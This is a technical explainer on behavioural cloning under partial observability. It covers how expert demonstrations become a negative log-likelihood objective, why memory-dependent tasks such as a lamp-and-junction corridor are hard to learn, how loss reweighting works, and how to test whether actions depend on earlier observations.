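# Behavioural cloning under partial observability: the training objective and why it is hard to optimise

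## Behavioural cloning, partial observability and memory

Behavioural cloning trains a computer program to do a task by having it predict what a competent performer, called the expert, did in the same situation. The expert is often a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm by remote control, and sometimes another program. A demonstration records one episode as a sequence of observations, each with the action the expert took after it. Training produces a policy, a function that gives a probability for each action, given what the agent (the robot or program that acts) has observed. Training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the expert's recorded actions, which in practice means minimising a negative log-likelihood. The policy then acts by itself, and its actions help to determine what it observes next. An episode of this kind is called a rollout.

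Behavioural cloning goes back to the late 1980s, when Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van, at first using 1,200 simulated road images (*ALVINN*, 1988). *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes a later network that learned from a human driver, with the camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the target. It learned in about five minutes and drove at up to 20 miles an hour. Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001) describes the same method for flying, with a program that extracted control rules from about 90,000 logged events in a flight simulator. The method is now used to train robots. Many current systems are vision-language-action models, which are large networks, pretrained on images and text, that map camera images and a written instruction to movements.

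### States, observations and histories

The state of an environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives. Partial observability means that the current observation does not reveal everything about the state that matters for the next action. For example, a single frame from a car's forward camera does not show how fast the cars ahead are moving or whether there is a car alongside (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*).

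The standard model of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
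- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" describes the states. Given the present state and action, knowing earlier states does not help predict the next one. Behavioural cloning does not use R, because the learner receives no reward and learns from the expert's actions instead.

Observations lack the Markov property. Two states can look identical but require different actions, which roboticists call perceptual aliasing. A memoryless policy, which receives only the current observation, has to treat them alike. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a large office building, where such a policy would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness helps a little, because the robot will sometimes pick the right action and is less likely to loop forever, but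 it needs its history to perform really well.

The history at step t is the list of observations up to that step, along with past actions where the policy receives them:

h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

A policy with memory is then π(a_t | h_t), the probability of action a_t given that history. The full history is enough to act on in the sense that it contains everything the agent has received, so no policy the agent could run would have more information. If two episodes have produced the same history, the agent cannot tell them apart, even if the underlying states differ.

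Histories get long, however, and most of what they contain is useless. The classical summary is the belief state, written b, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. After action a and observation o, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The belief update computes where the action could have led from each state the agent might have been in, weights each result by how well it fits the new observation, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

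Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. It moves east and does not see the goal. This makes cell 2 a less likely starting point, because a successful move from there would have reached the goal, and the belief over the four cells becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the agent assigns cell 4 a probability of 0.736. Its observation was the same throughout, so all its information about position came from combining that observation with earlier actions and observations.

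A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. Computing the belief requires T and O. A cloning learner normally has neither, so it has to use the raw history or learn its own summary of it.

An imitator may need a smaller memory than a belief state. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, conclude that to reproduce a particular expert, a policy needs to remember only the distinctions that will change the expert's later behaviour and that future observations will not supply again in time. In one of their robot tasks, a hidden mass takes any of up to 512 values and affects how the arm moves, but never which action the expert chooses. An imitator can therefore ignore the mass, although a belief state would track it. The memory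 they trained ignored it almost entirely, carrying about 0.03 bits during grasping when there were 512 possible masses.

Their analysis assumes that the history determines how the expert behaves. But if the expert used information that the learner never observes, even a perfect memory of the learner's own observations may not be enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

### The junction task

A small example illustrates most of the later difficulties. An agent starts at one end of a corridor. At step 1, a lamp shows left or right with equal probability, then goes dark permanently. The agent walks forward until step 50, when it sees a junction and must turn in the direction the lamp showed. It has three actions: forward, left and right. Trying to turn anywhere other than the junction wastes a step but has no other effect. The expert never wastes a step, so every demonstration consists of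 49 steps forward and one correct turn.

The state here consists of the agent's position, the side that the lamp showed and whether the lamp is still lit. But the observations between the lamp and the junction are all the same, and the junction looks the same in both kinds of episode. Past actions don't distinguish the two kinds either, since the expert walks forward 49 times in both.

A memoryless policy can therefore learn to walk and to turn at the junction, but not which way to turn. If it goes left there with probability p, it succeeds with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for every p. The context length is the number of steps that the policy receives as input, including the present one. Increasing it does not help until it reaches 50, because a shorter input at the junction does not include the lamp.

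The belief state is very simple. Before the agent sees the lamp, left and right each have probability one half. Afterwards, one of them has probability 1, and this doesn't change in the corridor because darkness is equally likely in both cases. The agent can therefore solve the task by remembering one bit for 49 steps.

The design comes from a maze that Bakker used to test recurrent networks in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). The maze had a "road sign" at the start and corridors of 5 to 70 steps. It is still a standard test of memory; *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version with a hallway of length 10. Bakker's agent learned by trial and error from rewards (4 for the correct turn, −0.1 for the wrong one), so it first had to learn to reach the junction. In the cloning version,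 every demonstration already reaches the junction, so the agent doesn't have to explore, but it still has to remember the sign.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of today's high-performing robot policies act on the current observation alone or on a very short window of recent ones, and *StateMem* (2026) reports the same of vision-language-action models. Such policies would do no better than chance at this junction. They can still do well on the many benchmarks that do not require memory, but they struggle with tasks like searching a cluttered scene for an object or adding an exact number of ingredients, where the robot has to know what it has already done.

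One reason for leaving memory out is that a robot must choose its next movement within a few hundred milliseconds, and each extra camera frame takes time to process. This limit is beginning to ease. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) added a compressed video memory for recent events and a running written summary of older ones to a vision-language-action model, which then carried out kitchen tasks that needed up to fifteen minutes of memory. The other reason is that several groups have added past observations to a cloned policy and found that it performed worse.

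### Three failures that look alike

A policy with access to history can fail in three ways, each with a different cause. Describing the training objective as "hard to optimise" conflates them.

In the simplest sense, optimisation is hard when the training loss does not fall. On the junction task, the policy learns to walk and to turn at the junction, but it keeps choosing the direction at random for many epochs because training has not yet found the connection with the lamp. Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) write of "difficult and unstable optimization" in this sense in *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*. They trained Transformers, networks that can look back at any earlier step in their input, on tasks built to require memory, and the loss stayed flat for long stretches. On three of the six tasks, some runs ended with nearly perfect success and others with close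 to zero, although only the random seed differed. The successful runs show that the network could represent a good solution and that the demonstrations contained enough information to find it, so in the other runs it was the optimisation that failed.

In the second failure, the policy achieves a low loss by learning the wrong rule. Wen and colleagues describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that receives the last few frames can infer from them what the driver was just doing and predict that the driver will keep doing it. This copying rule is right at every step of the demonstration except the one where the driver moves from brake to throttle. Its loss is therefore low on both training and held-out demonstrations, but a car that followed it would never set off. Pomerleau had recognised the danger in 1988. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether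 the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. The two almost always agree, so early in training he set the input to random values to stop the network from simply copying it to the output.

The third failure cannot be detected on the demonstrations, whereas copying can be if one checks the right step. The policy learns a rule that is correct at every step of every demonstration but fails in rollouts. Suppose that a policy for the junction task has learned to turn according to what it observed 49 steps earlier. In the demonstrations, that observation is always the lamp. In a rollout, the policy makes one useless attempt to turn in the corridor and reaches the junction one step late, at step 51, so the observation from 49 steps earlier is of a dark corridor. The expert never lost a step,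 so nothing in the data distinguished "49 steps ago" from "when the lamp was lit". Pomerleau met a version of this problem that did not involve memory. A person who drives well stays in the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to get back there. He shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van had strayed, and corrected the steering direction to match.

Only the first of these is an optimisation failure in the strict sense. Optimisation is the search for parameters that make the training loss small, and a policy that counts back 49 steps has succeeded at it completely. The copying policy has very nearly succeeded. (The boundary is a little blurred there, since learning to watch the traffic light would lower its loss slightly further, and a run that never gets that far has in a small way stalled too.)

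The distinction matters in practice because fitting the demonstrations more closely remedies a stalled loss, but may not help when the learned rule fails in rollouts, and can even do harm. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every episode, so the policy had to keep track of how many it had pressed. They then also trained the policy to predict the true number of presses so far. Its predictions improved on expert demonstrations it had not seen before but got worse in rollouts, and its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

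## Turning expert trajectories into a negative log-likelihood objective

The three failures differ in what happens to the training loss. This loss comes from maximum likelihood, the statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. In behavioural cloning, the data are the demonstrations, and the parameters θ are the numbers in the policy π_θ that training adjusts.

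### From trajectories to a sum of logarithms

Suppose that the policy itself had produced a demonstration of L steps. Let ρ(s_1, o_1) be the probability that an episode starts in state s_1 with observation o_1. The joint probability of the demonstration and the states behind it is a product of everything that had to happen:

P(demonstration, states) = ρ(s_1, o_1) · π_θ(a_1 | h_1) · ∏_{t=2…L} T(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t) · O(s_t, a_{t−1}, o_t) · π_θ(a_t | h_t)

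The demonstration does not record the states, so its own probability is the sum of this product over every possible sequence of states. The policy does not see the states either. Its factors are therefore the same for every sequence, and they move outside the sum:

P(demonstration) = C · ∏_{t=1…L} π_θ(a_t | h_t)

C contains all the starting, transition and observation terms, summed over the state sequences. The learner usually cannot compute C, but it doesn't need to, because C does not depend on θ. Taking the logarithm gives log C + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | h_t), and only the second part changes during training. Adding up N demonstrations and reversing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood:

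loss(θ) = − Σ_{i=1…N} Σ_{t=1…L_i} log π_θ(a_t^i | h_t^i)

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, give the same derivation for an agent that sees the full state. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also fits a model of the transitions, and its log-likelihood splits into one sum for the policy and another for the transitions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, treat the loss as a way of estimating the expert's whole distribution of trajectories, and derive performance guarantees from that. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) uses the formula outside robotics, for language models that operate a computer terminal, with a stronger model as the expert.

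The derivation assumes that the learner's policy acts on the visible history alone, but the expert may have acted on more information. In that case, Yu (2026) points out in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, minimising the loss can at best recover how often each action followed a given visible history, not the rule the expert used.

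The history in every term of the loss also comes from the expert. Training never runs the policy, so the loss at step 50 of the junction task measures what the policy would do after the expert had taken the first 49 steps.

With few possible inputs, the loss can be minimised by counting. Xu and colleagues set the probability of an action in a state to the fraction of demonstrations passing through that state, at that step, in which the expert took that action. Where no demonstration visited a state, the likelihood does not constrain the probabilities, and they make all actions equally likely. With long histories of camera images, almost every new input is absent from the demonstrations, because no two recordings match exactly. A neural network gives a useful answer for such inputs only because it applies the same parameters to all histories. The loss does not determine how the network should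 generalise, so "turn as the lamp showed" and "turn as the observation 49 steps ago showed" can score equally well.

### What the action model turns the loss into

The formula does not specify what kind of distribution π_θ is. For discrete actions, the network outputs one probability per action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that the loss at each step is then the cross-entropy between those probabilities and a label that puts probability 1 on the expert's action. If the policy gives that action probability 0.9, the loss is 0.105; at 0.5 it is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for indecision. Yue and colleagues used this form of the loss in the memory tasks where training stalled.

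Steering angles and joint velocities are continuous. The simplest model for them is a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ², whose mean μ_θ(h) is the network's output:

−log π_θ(a | h) = ‖a − μ_θ(h)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Minimising this is the same as minimising squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is the average action. Suppose the junction agent steers by angle, with −90° for left and 90° for right. A memoryless policy of this kind predicts 0° and walks into the wall, whereas the discrete policy turns the right way half the time.

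A mixture of several Gaussians can put one peak on the left turn and another on the right. But if the variances are free, its likelihood has no upper limit. One component can sit exactly on a recorded action and shrink its standard deviation, which raises the density there without bound, while a second, wider component keeps the loss on all the other actions finite. In one dimension, each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation lowers the loss at that action by ln 10, or about 2.3. (A single Gaussian has the same problem if its variance depends on the input and the network can tell the training histories apart.)

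The problem can arise without memorising individual examples. If a robot stands still for part of every demonstration and its recorded command is exactly zero each time, the loss can fall indefinitely on those steps without the policy improving on the steps that matter. The usual precautions are to set a lower limit on the variance, or to divide the range of actions into bins and go back to cross-entropy.

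Losses for continuous actions are also hard to interpret by themselves. They can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1, and they depend on the units of the actions. Recording the same actions in millimetres instead of metres adds ln 1000 (about 6.9) to the loss for each action dimension. Losses are comparable only if they are computed with the same representation of the actions.

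Diffusion policies avoid choosing a formula for the distribution. Training adds random Gaussian noise ε to the expert's action a, which gives z = α_k a + σ_k ε at noise level k. The network f then estimates the noise from z, k and the history, with the loss

E ‖ε − f(z, k, h)‖²

To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. The loss is again a squared error, but the policy does not end up at the average action, because the noisy action z still contains some information about the original action. At a low noise level, a value of z near −90° almost certainly came from a left turn, so the network can estimate the noise accordingly.

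This loss is a surrogate for the negative log-likelihood. One particular weighting of the noise levels makes it an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, but common practice is to weight the noise-prediction errors equally. A network can equally well estimate the clean action, but an unweighted loss on the action changes the weighting, because the squared error in the action is σ_k²/α_k² times the squared error in the noise, a factor that becomes very large at high noise levels. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), training on the unweighted action error gave noticeably different results from the standard loss, and correcting for the factor restored near-optimal success rates.

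Many robot policies predict an action chunk, meaning several future actions from one input. (Chunks mainly help in rollouts, by limiting how errors compound.) The loss for a chunk of K actions is the negative logarithm of their joint probability, which the chain rule splits up:

−log π_θ(a_t, …, a_{t+K−1} | h_t) = − Σ_{j=0…K−1} log π_θ(a_{t+j} | h_t, a_t, …, a_{t+j−1})

Some models do not condition each action on the earlier actions in the chunk, and treat the K actions as independent given the history. Suppose turning at the junction takes two actions, both left or both right. A memoryless policy with the joint model has a loss of ln 2 for the pair, because the first action determines the second. With the independent model, the loss is 2 ln 2, and half of the sampled pairs contain one left and one right.

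If training starts a chunk at every step of a demonstration, most actions appear in K different chunks and are predicted from a different input in each. The total is then no longer the log-likelihood of the trajectory, because it counts these actions K times. The junction turn is one of them, so its share of all the predictions stays about the same.

### The lowest reachable loss

Let x stand for whatever the policy receives as input: o_t for a memoryless policy, h_t for a policy with the full history. Let p(a | x) be the true frequency of the expert's actions given that input. The expected loss per step has two parts:

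E[−log π_θ(a | x)] = H(a | x) + E[KL(p(a | x) ‖ π_θ(a | x))]

The first part, H(a | x), is the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the expert's action is given only x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they agree. Training can change only the second part, so minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the expert to the policy, as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes. The lowest possible loss is therefore H(a | x). When actions are discrete and x does not fully determine the expert's action, even a perfect imitator has a loss above zero.

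Adding history to the input lowers this floor by

I(a_t; h_t | o_t) = H(a_t | o_t) − H(a_t | h_t)

which is the conditional mutual information between the action and the history, given the current observation. A memoryless policy that has already reached its own floor can gain at most this much from memory.

*DSSP* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mutual information to define when history is useful to an imitator. It can be zero even when two states look alike, because the expert may act the same way in both or may tell them apart using information that the history does not contain. One of the paper's robot tasks meets the condition. The robot swaps two objects by way of a spare slot, and the demonstrations include swaps in both directions. When an object is in the spare slot, the camera image does not show which way it should go next. A policy with only a short context sometimes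 moved it back to where it came from.

They also prove the same result for diffusion policies, where history lowers the best possible denoising loss exactly when the mutual information is positive. This is because the best noise estimate determines the whole distribution of the expert's actions, so any change in that distribution affects the loss. Squared error on the action itself is less sensitive, because with a fixed-variance Gaussian, history lowers the minimum loss only if it changes the average action. For example, if seeing the past changed an expert's choice from "left or right" to "straight on", the average would stay at 0° and the best squared-error prediction would be the same with or without memory.

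Guan and colleagues say that their result concerns the best possible loss on the expert's own data. It does not guarantee that a network will find that minimum from limited demonstrations, or that the policy will then do better in rollouts.

The floor also limits what any missing information could be worth. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) gives the inequality H(A | S) ≥ I(A; Z | S), where Z is a variable that the policy does not observe. For discrete actions, if a memoryless policy reaches a loss of 0.0139 per step, no hidden variable or forgotten event can account for more than 0.0139 per step. (The inequality can fail for continuous actions, whose entropy can be negative.)

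The floor is unknown for real data, but the loss sometimes visibly approaches it. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, cloned AutoAscend, a rule-based program that plays the dungeon game NetHack and keeps extensive records of what it has seen. As they increased the computing budget, the loss in many of their games followed a power law plus a constant, and that constant can be read as an estimate of the floor for the given input. In NetHack, the loss fell considerably as the context length grew to 4,096 steps and only marginally after that. It also fell when they added the player's inventory, which AutoAscend uses and earlier cloning work had usually left out. These losses come from trained networks, so the improvements may reflect easier fitting as well as a lower floor.

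The mutual information at a step measures only how much memory helps predict the action at that step. Li and colleagues describe a robot that sees which side of an object to grasp and which slot to place it in, then waits. During the wait, the expert's action depends on neither cue, so history cannot lower the loss, but the policy still has to hold two bits of information until the grasp and one bit until the placement. Remembering can lower the loss only at the steps where the robot uses what it remembered.

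### The junction task in numbers

In the junction task, a memoryless policy can predict the expert's first 49 actions perfectly, with a loss of zero. At step 50 it gives each direction probability one half, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of one bit. The average loss over the 50 steps is 0.0139 nats. The policy's action accuracy is 99 per cent, because it is always right at the first 49 steps and right half the time at the last, but it succeeds in only 50 per cent of episodes.

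If there were no other source of loss, even 0.0139 would stand out, because a policy with memory can reach exactly zero. But human demonstrations do have other sources of loss. Suppose the expert can step forward in two harmless ways and picks the rarer one at random about 9 per cent of the time. This adds roughly 0.3 nats of unavoidable loss at each of the other 49 steps, or 14.7 nats altogether, so learning to use the lamp lowers the total loss by only about 4.5 per cent. In a corridor ten times as long, it would lower the total loss by less than half of one per cent.

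| Demonstrations | Lowest total loss without memory | Lowest total loss with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, no random variation | 0.693 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 steps, 0.3 nats at each of the other 49 | 15.39 | 14.70 | 4.5% |
| 500 steps, 0.3 nats at each of the other 499 | 150.39 | 149.70 | 0.46% |

In all three rows, memory raises the success rate from 50 to 100 per cent. The loss weights each step equally, but success here depends on a single step. Because the turn makes up a small share of the loss, it also contributes little to the gradient, which determines the direction in which training adjusts the parameters.

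The average loss over steps is more misleading in some tasks than in others. Tuyls and colleagues found that lower loss was strongly correlated with higher game scores in all of their games, but they deliberately chose games in which points accumulate fairly steadily. The junction task, by contrast, has one decisive step and no partial credit.

### Giving the decisive steps more weight

One response is to change the weight of each step in the loss. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, did this for policies that copied the driver's previous action. They reasoned that training favours copying whenever it fails on fewer steps than a good policy does. In a simplified version where each failure has a loss of 1, the average loss from copying is the fraction of steps at which the expert changes action. A policy that drives well can have a larger training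 error than that if the images are hard to interpret or the data are noisy. Raising the weight of the steps where the expert changes action increases the loss from copying.

The method first trains a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions, without any images. Steps where this network has a large error are likely to be keyframes, such as the moment when a traffic light turns green. The policy then trains on the usual squared error, with extra weight on those steps. Finding the weights took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset.

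They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a standard set of 100 hours of demonstrations and 100 test routes in dense traffic. A policy given only the current frame completed 42.7 per cent of the routes. Adding six earlier frames reduced this to 33.0 per cent, and reweighting brought it back to 43.4. The reweighted policy did about as well as the single-frame one, probably because the input already included the car's speed, the main information the earlier frames could have added. When they withheld the speed, the single-frame policy completed 9.2 per cent, the ordinary history policy 25.7 and the reweighted one 36.8. The method also increased rewards in three simulated walking and running tasks, for example from 740 to 951 for a hopping robot.

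The choice of which steps to emphasise mattered. With the speed available, giving more weight to rare types of action reduced the success rate to 20.3 per cent, and repeatedly adding weight to the examples the policy got wrong reduced it to 3.0 per cent.

The prediction errors help to explain the gain. With the speed available, the reweighted policy was much more accurate than the ordinary history policy at keyframes and slightly less accurate elsewhere. Its overall error on held-out demonstrations was marginally higher, although it drove better. With the speed withheld, its overall error was lower, even on the training data and even when measured without the extra weights. Ordinary training minimised that same unweighted error but reached a higher value. At least in that case, the unweighted loss had a better solution that ordinary training failed to find, so part of the problem was optimisation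 itself.

Later papers have used related methods. *Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a large model to play computer games from recorded keyboard and mouse input, in which more than 90 per cent of actions repeat the one before. It halved the weight of an action with each further repetition. Overall accuracy on recorded games fell from 59 to 47 per cent, but accuracy on non-repeated actions rose from 12 to 39 per cent. Success in live play rose from 14.5 to 22.2 per cent on combat tasks and from 37.8 to 42.3 per cent on tasks with graphical interfaces. It changed little on tasks that involved moving through a simulated world (44.9 to 46.2 per cent). With a similar aim, *TSD* (2026) samples critical moments of the demonstrations more densely.

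Weights of this kind can distort the policy because they depend on the action the expert then took, as well as on the history. Under cross-entropy, the optimal probability of an action becomes proportional to its true probability multiplied by its weight. Positive weights that depended only on the history would not change the optimum of a flexible enough policy. Suppose an expert in one of these games has pressed the same key three times and switches next with probability 0.1. A fourth press has weight 1/8 and a switch has weight 1, so the optimal policy switches with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8), or about 0.47. There is no distortion where the history fully determines the expert's action. Wen and colleagues reported a related difficulty. When keyframes had too much weight, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. They also warned that wrongly recorded actions would look like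 keyframes and receive high weights.

In the junction task the method would work as intended. Past actions do not predict the direction of the turn, so step 50 would receive extra weight. With a weight of 10 there, learning to use the lamp would lower the total loss in the noisy 50-step version by 32 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent. But a change of action is only a rough sign that memory is needed. A driver who sets off at a green light changes action in response to the current image. If the lamp had a third setting, for straight on, the agent would need its memory just as much in those episodes, but the step would get no extra weight because the expert would keep walking.

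*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) measures how strongly task success depends on the action taken in a given state, which is the property the junction example suggests. It learns this measure from rollouts of a trained policy, so the measure cannot supply weights for the first round of training.

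## Testing whether the right action depends on earlier observations

The conditional mutual information between action and history is hard to compute from camera images. A practical substitute is to train several predictors of the expert's action that differ only in their input, and compare their errors on held-out demonstrations. This needs no rollouts, so it can be done before choosing a model.

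### The procedure

1. Split the data by whole demonstrations. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of individual steps would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set.
2. Train one predictor of a_t on the current observation o_t, several on a single older observation o_{t−d} with different delays d, and at least one on a window of observations ending at o_t. Leave past actions out of the input, because a predictor can get a low error by copying them.
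3. Score all the predictors on the same steps. With a delay of 20 there is no input for the first 20 actions of an episode, so those actions have to be left out for every predictor.
4. Compare the average errors, then plot the error step by step along individual demonstrations. Repeat with several random seeds, and confirm the best delay on demonstrations that played no part in choosing it.

A window of observations contains the most information, but its larger size makes it harder to fit, so a predictor that uses it can have a higher error than one that uses only the current observation, even when the past matters. Comparing a single older observation with the current one is fairer because they are the same size. The older observation will usually predict the action worse because it is out of date, so if it predicts better, that is strong evidence that the past matters.

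Three simple cases show why the procedure needs all of these inputs. The first is the junction task. In the second, a demonstrator reaches a handle, waits ten steps and then pulls it. In the third, from *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), a demonstrator starts somewhere on a line with an exit at each end, picks a direction at random and keeps going that way.

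| Demonstrations | Current observation | One older observation | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction task | Loss of ln 2 at the turn | No loss at the turn if exactly 49 steps old | No loss with 50 or more observations |
| Ten-step pause | Uncertain throughout the pause | No loss if at least 10 steps old | No loss with 11 or more observations |
| Random direction on a line | Uncertain, except near the exits | About the same as the current observation | No loss after the first step with 2 or more observations |

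A search over delays of up to 20 steps would miss the lamp, so a negative result applies only to the delays tested. Even for those delays, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because training may have failed to find the connection, as it did in some of Yue and colleagues' runs.

Negative log-likelihood, where the model provides it, is a better error measure than squared error, which can fail to detect that history is useful. For diffusion policies that predict chunks of actions, the denoising loss is a poor choice. Lazzati and colleagues point out that the network receives noisy versions of the neighbouring actions in the chunk, which can reveal the action it is supposed to predict. They instead sampled complete actions from the policy, averaged them and measured the squared error of the average.

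### Human demonstrations on Libero-90

One test of this kind used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, recorded at 20 steps per second. A diffusion policy was trained on half of the demonstrations to predict the next 20 actions from a single observation, made up of two camera images and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. The first of the 20 actions is predicted from the current observation and the eleventh from an observation ten steps old, so one network could be tested at every delay from 0 to 19 steps. The error on the other half of the demonstrations, averaged over three training seeds, was lowest at a delay of ten steps, or half a second. Every delay from 1 to 17 steps gave a lower error than the current observation.

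This could not happen with ideal predictors if the demonstrator had chosen each action from the current observation alone. In that case, o_{t−10} could be related to a_t only through o_t, and the data-processing inequality would give

I(a_t; o_{t−10}) ≤ I(a_t; o_t)

The same reasoning applies to squared error. If o_{t−10} added nothing to o_t, the best prediction from o_t would be as good as the best prediction from both, and so at least as good as the best prediction from o_{t−10}. In the experiment, the prediction from o_{t−10} was better than the prediction from o_t, so the actions must have depended on something that the current observation did not show.

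Trained networks are imperfect predictors, so a quirk of training could explain the result, though using the same network for every delay makes this less likely. "Memoryless" here also refers to the recorded observations, so a person who reacted only to the present but could see something the cameras missed might produce the same pattern. Reaction time could also contribute, since an operator responds to the scene as it looked a moment ago. Lazzati and colleagues cite evidence that people update visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times a second.

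In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call an expert non-Markovian if its actions depend on past observations as well as the current one. They consider human experts inevitably non-Markovian, because people draw on earlier events, preferences and other unrecorded information even when they try not to.

### The pause at the drawer

One of the Libero-90 tasks is to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The arm moves down to the handle, grips it and pulls. At the handle it has to change direction, and the human demonstrator stops there for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip. Lazzati and colleagues plotted the prediction error along one held-out demonstration. The errors from the current observation and from a delayed one were about equal except around step 80, where the demonstrator paused and the error from the current observation was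 much higher.

During the pause the scene hardly changes, but the correct action changes from "wait" to "move". In the ten-step example, a memoryless policy is trained on eleven copies of the same image, ten labelled "wait" and one labelled "move", so it learns to wait with probability 10/11. In a rollout its pause would last ten steps on average, but exactly ten steps only 3.5 per cent of the time. The policy would move within the first three steps in a quarter of rollouts, possibly before the gripper had closed, and would wait for 30 steps or more in about 6 per cent. If it always chose the most probable action, it would never move.

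A delayed observation solves this by letting the policy time the pause. With a delay of ten steps, the image still shows the arm approaching the handle while the policy should wait. When the image first shows the arm at the handle, the arm has been there for ten steps and it is time to pull. A policy that executes a long enough chunk of actions between observations can also reproduce the pause.

Zeng and colleagues created such behaviour deliberately. They wrote a program that assembled a simulated table, choosing each action from only the current and previous states. They then made a non-Markovian version whose actions also depended on earlier states, with pauses of up to 16 steps and a varying number of repeated alignment movements. Their policies received two frames, which was enough to imitate the original program but not to tell how long a pause had lasted. When trained on the non-Markovian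 demonstrations, policies that re-planned often hovered over the table leg, repeating sensible approach movements without ever picking it up.

Such loops can arise even if no single demonstration contains one. If one demonstrator moves from position A to B and another moves from B to A, a policy that cannot tell which of them it is following may go back and forth between the two positions.

### Hidden facts and private plans

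*Chronos* (2026) notes that the same observation can call for different actions after different histories. This can happen because the environment hides information the task requires, or because the demonstrator is following a plan or timing a pause. Both causes can produce the same gap in prediction error, but they place different demands on the policy.

*Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, 2026) gives an example of a hidden fact. A simulated robot has to lift a bar and hold it level, but bars that look identical have different centres of mass. The demonstrator first grips the bar in the middle and, if it tilts, puts it down and grips it again nearer to its centre of mass. Once the bar is back on the table, its appearance doesn't show where the weight is, so the policy has to remember the tilt until it chooses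 the new grip. Editing the demonstrations would not remove this need.

The random walker on the line needs to remember only which way it is going. Its position is fully visible and either direction leads to an exit, so the policy needs no more information about the world, but it does have to keep going the same way. Demonstrators who pass a given point heading right must have started to its left, so the cloned policy, which sees only the current position, learns to go right with a probability roughly equal to the fraction of the line on its left. Near the middle, it often reverses direction. On a very long line with n positions, it reaches an exit within n steps in 1 − e^{−2}, or about 86 per cent, of episodes, while the demonstrator always does. With just one previous position as an extra input, the policy could infer which way it had been going.

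Another remedy is to give the policy the expert's plan as input. Zeng and colleagues did this in a simulated kitchen, where a scripted expert carried out four of seven possible subtasks in a random order. Because the policy received the chosen order, the expert's next move no longer depended on anything hidden from the policy.

Pauses can sometimes be cut from the data. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded demonstrations of a robot arm putting a ball in a basket, which began with a median of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. A diffusion policy trained on them failed to start moving in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling trimmed the idle opening, a policy trained with the same recipe failed to start in only 15 of 150. An idle opening does not always cause this failure. Two other types of policy, ACT and π0.5, started every time even with the untrimmed data, and two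 later diffusion policies trained on untrimmed data also started in most episodes.

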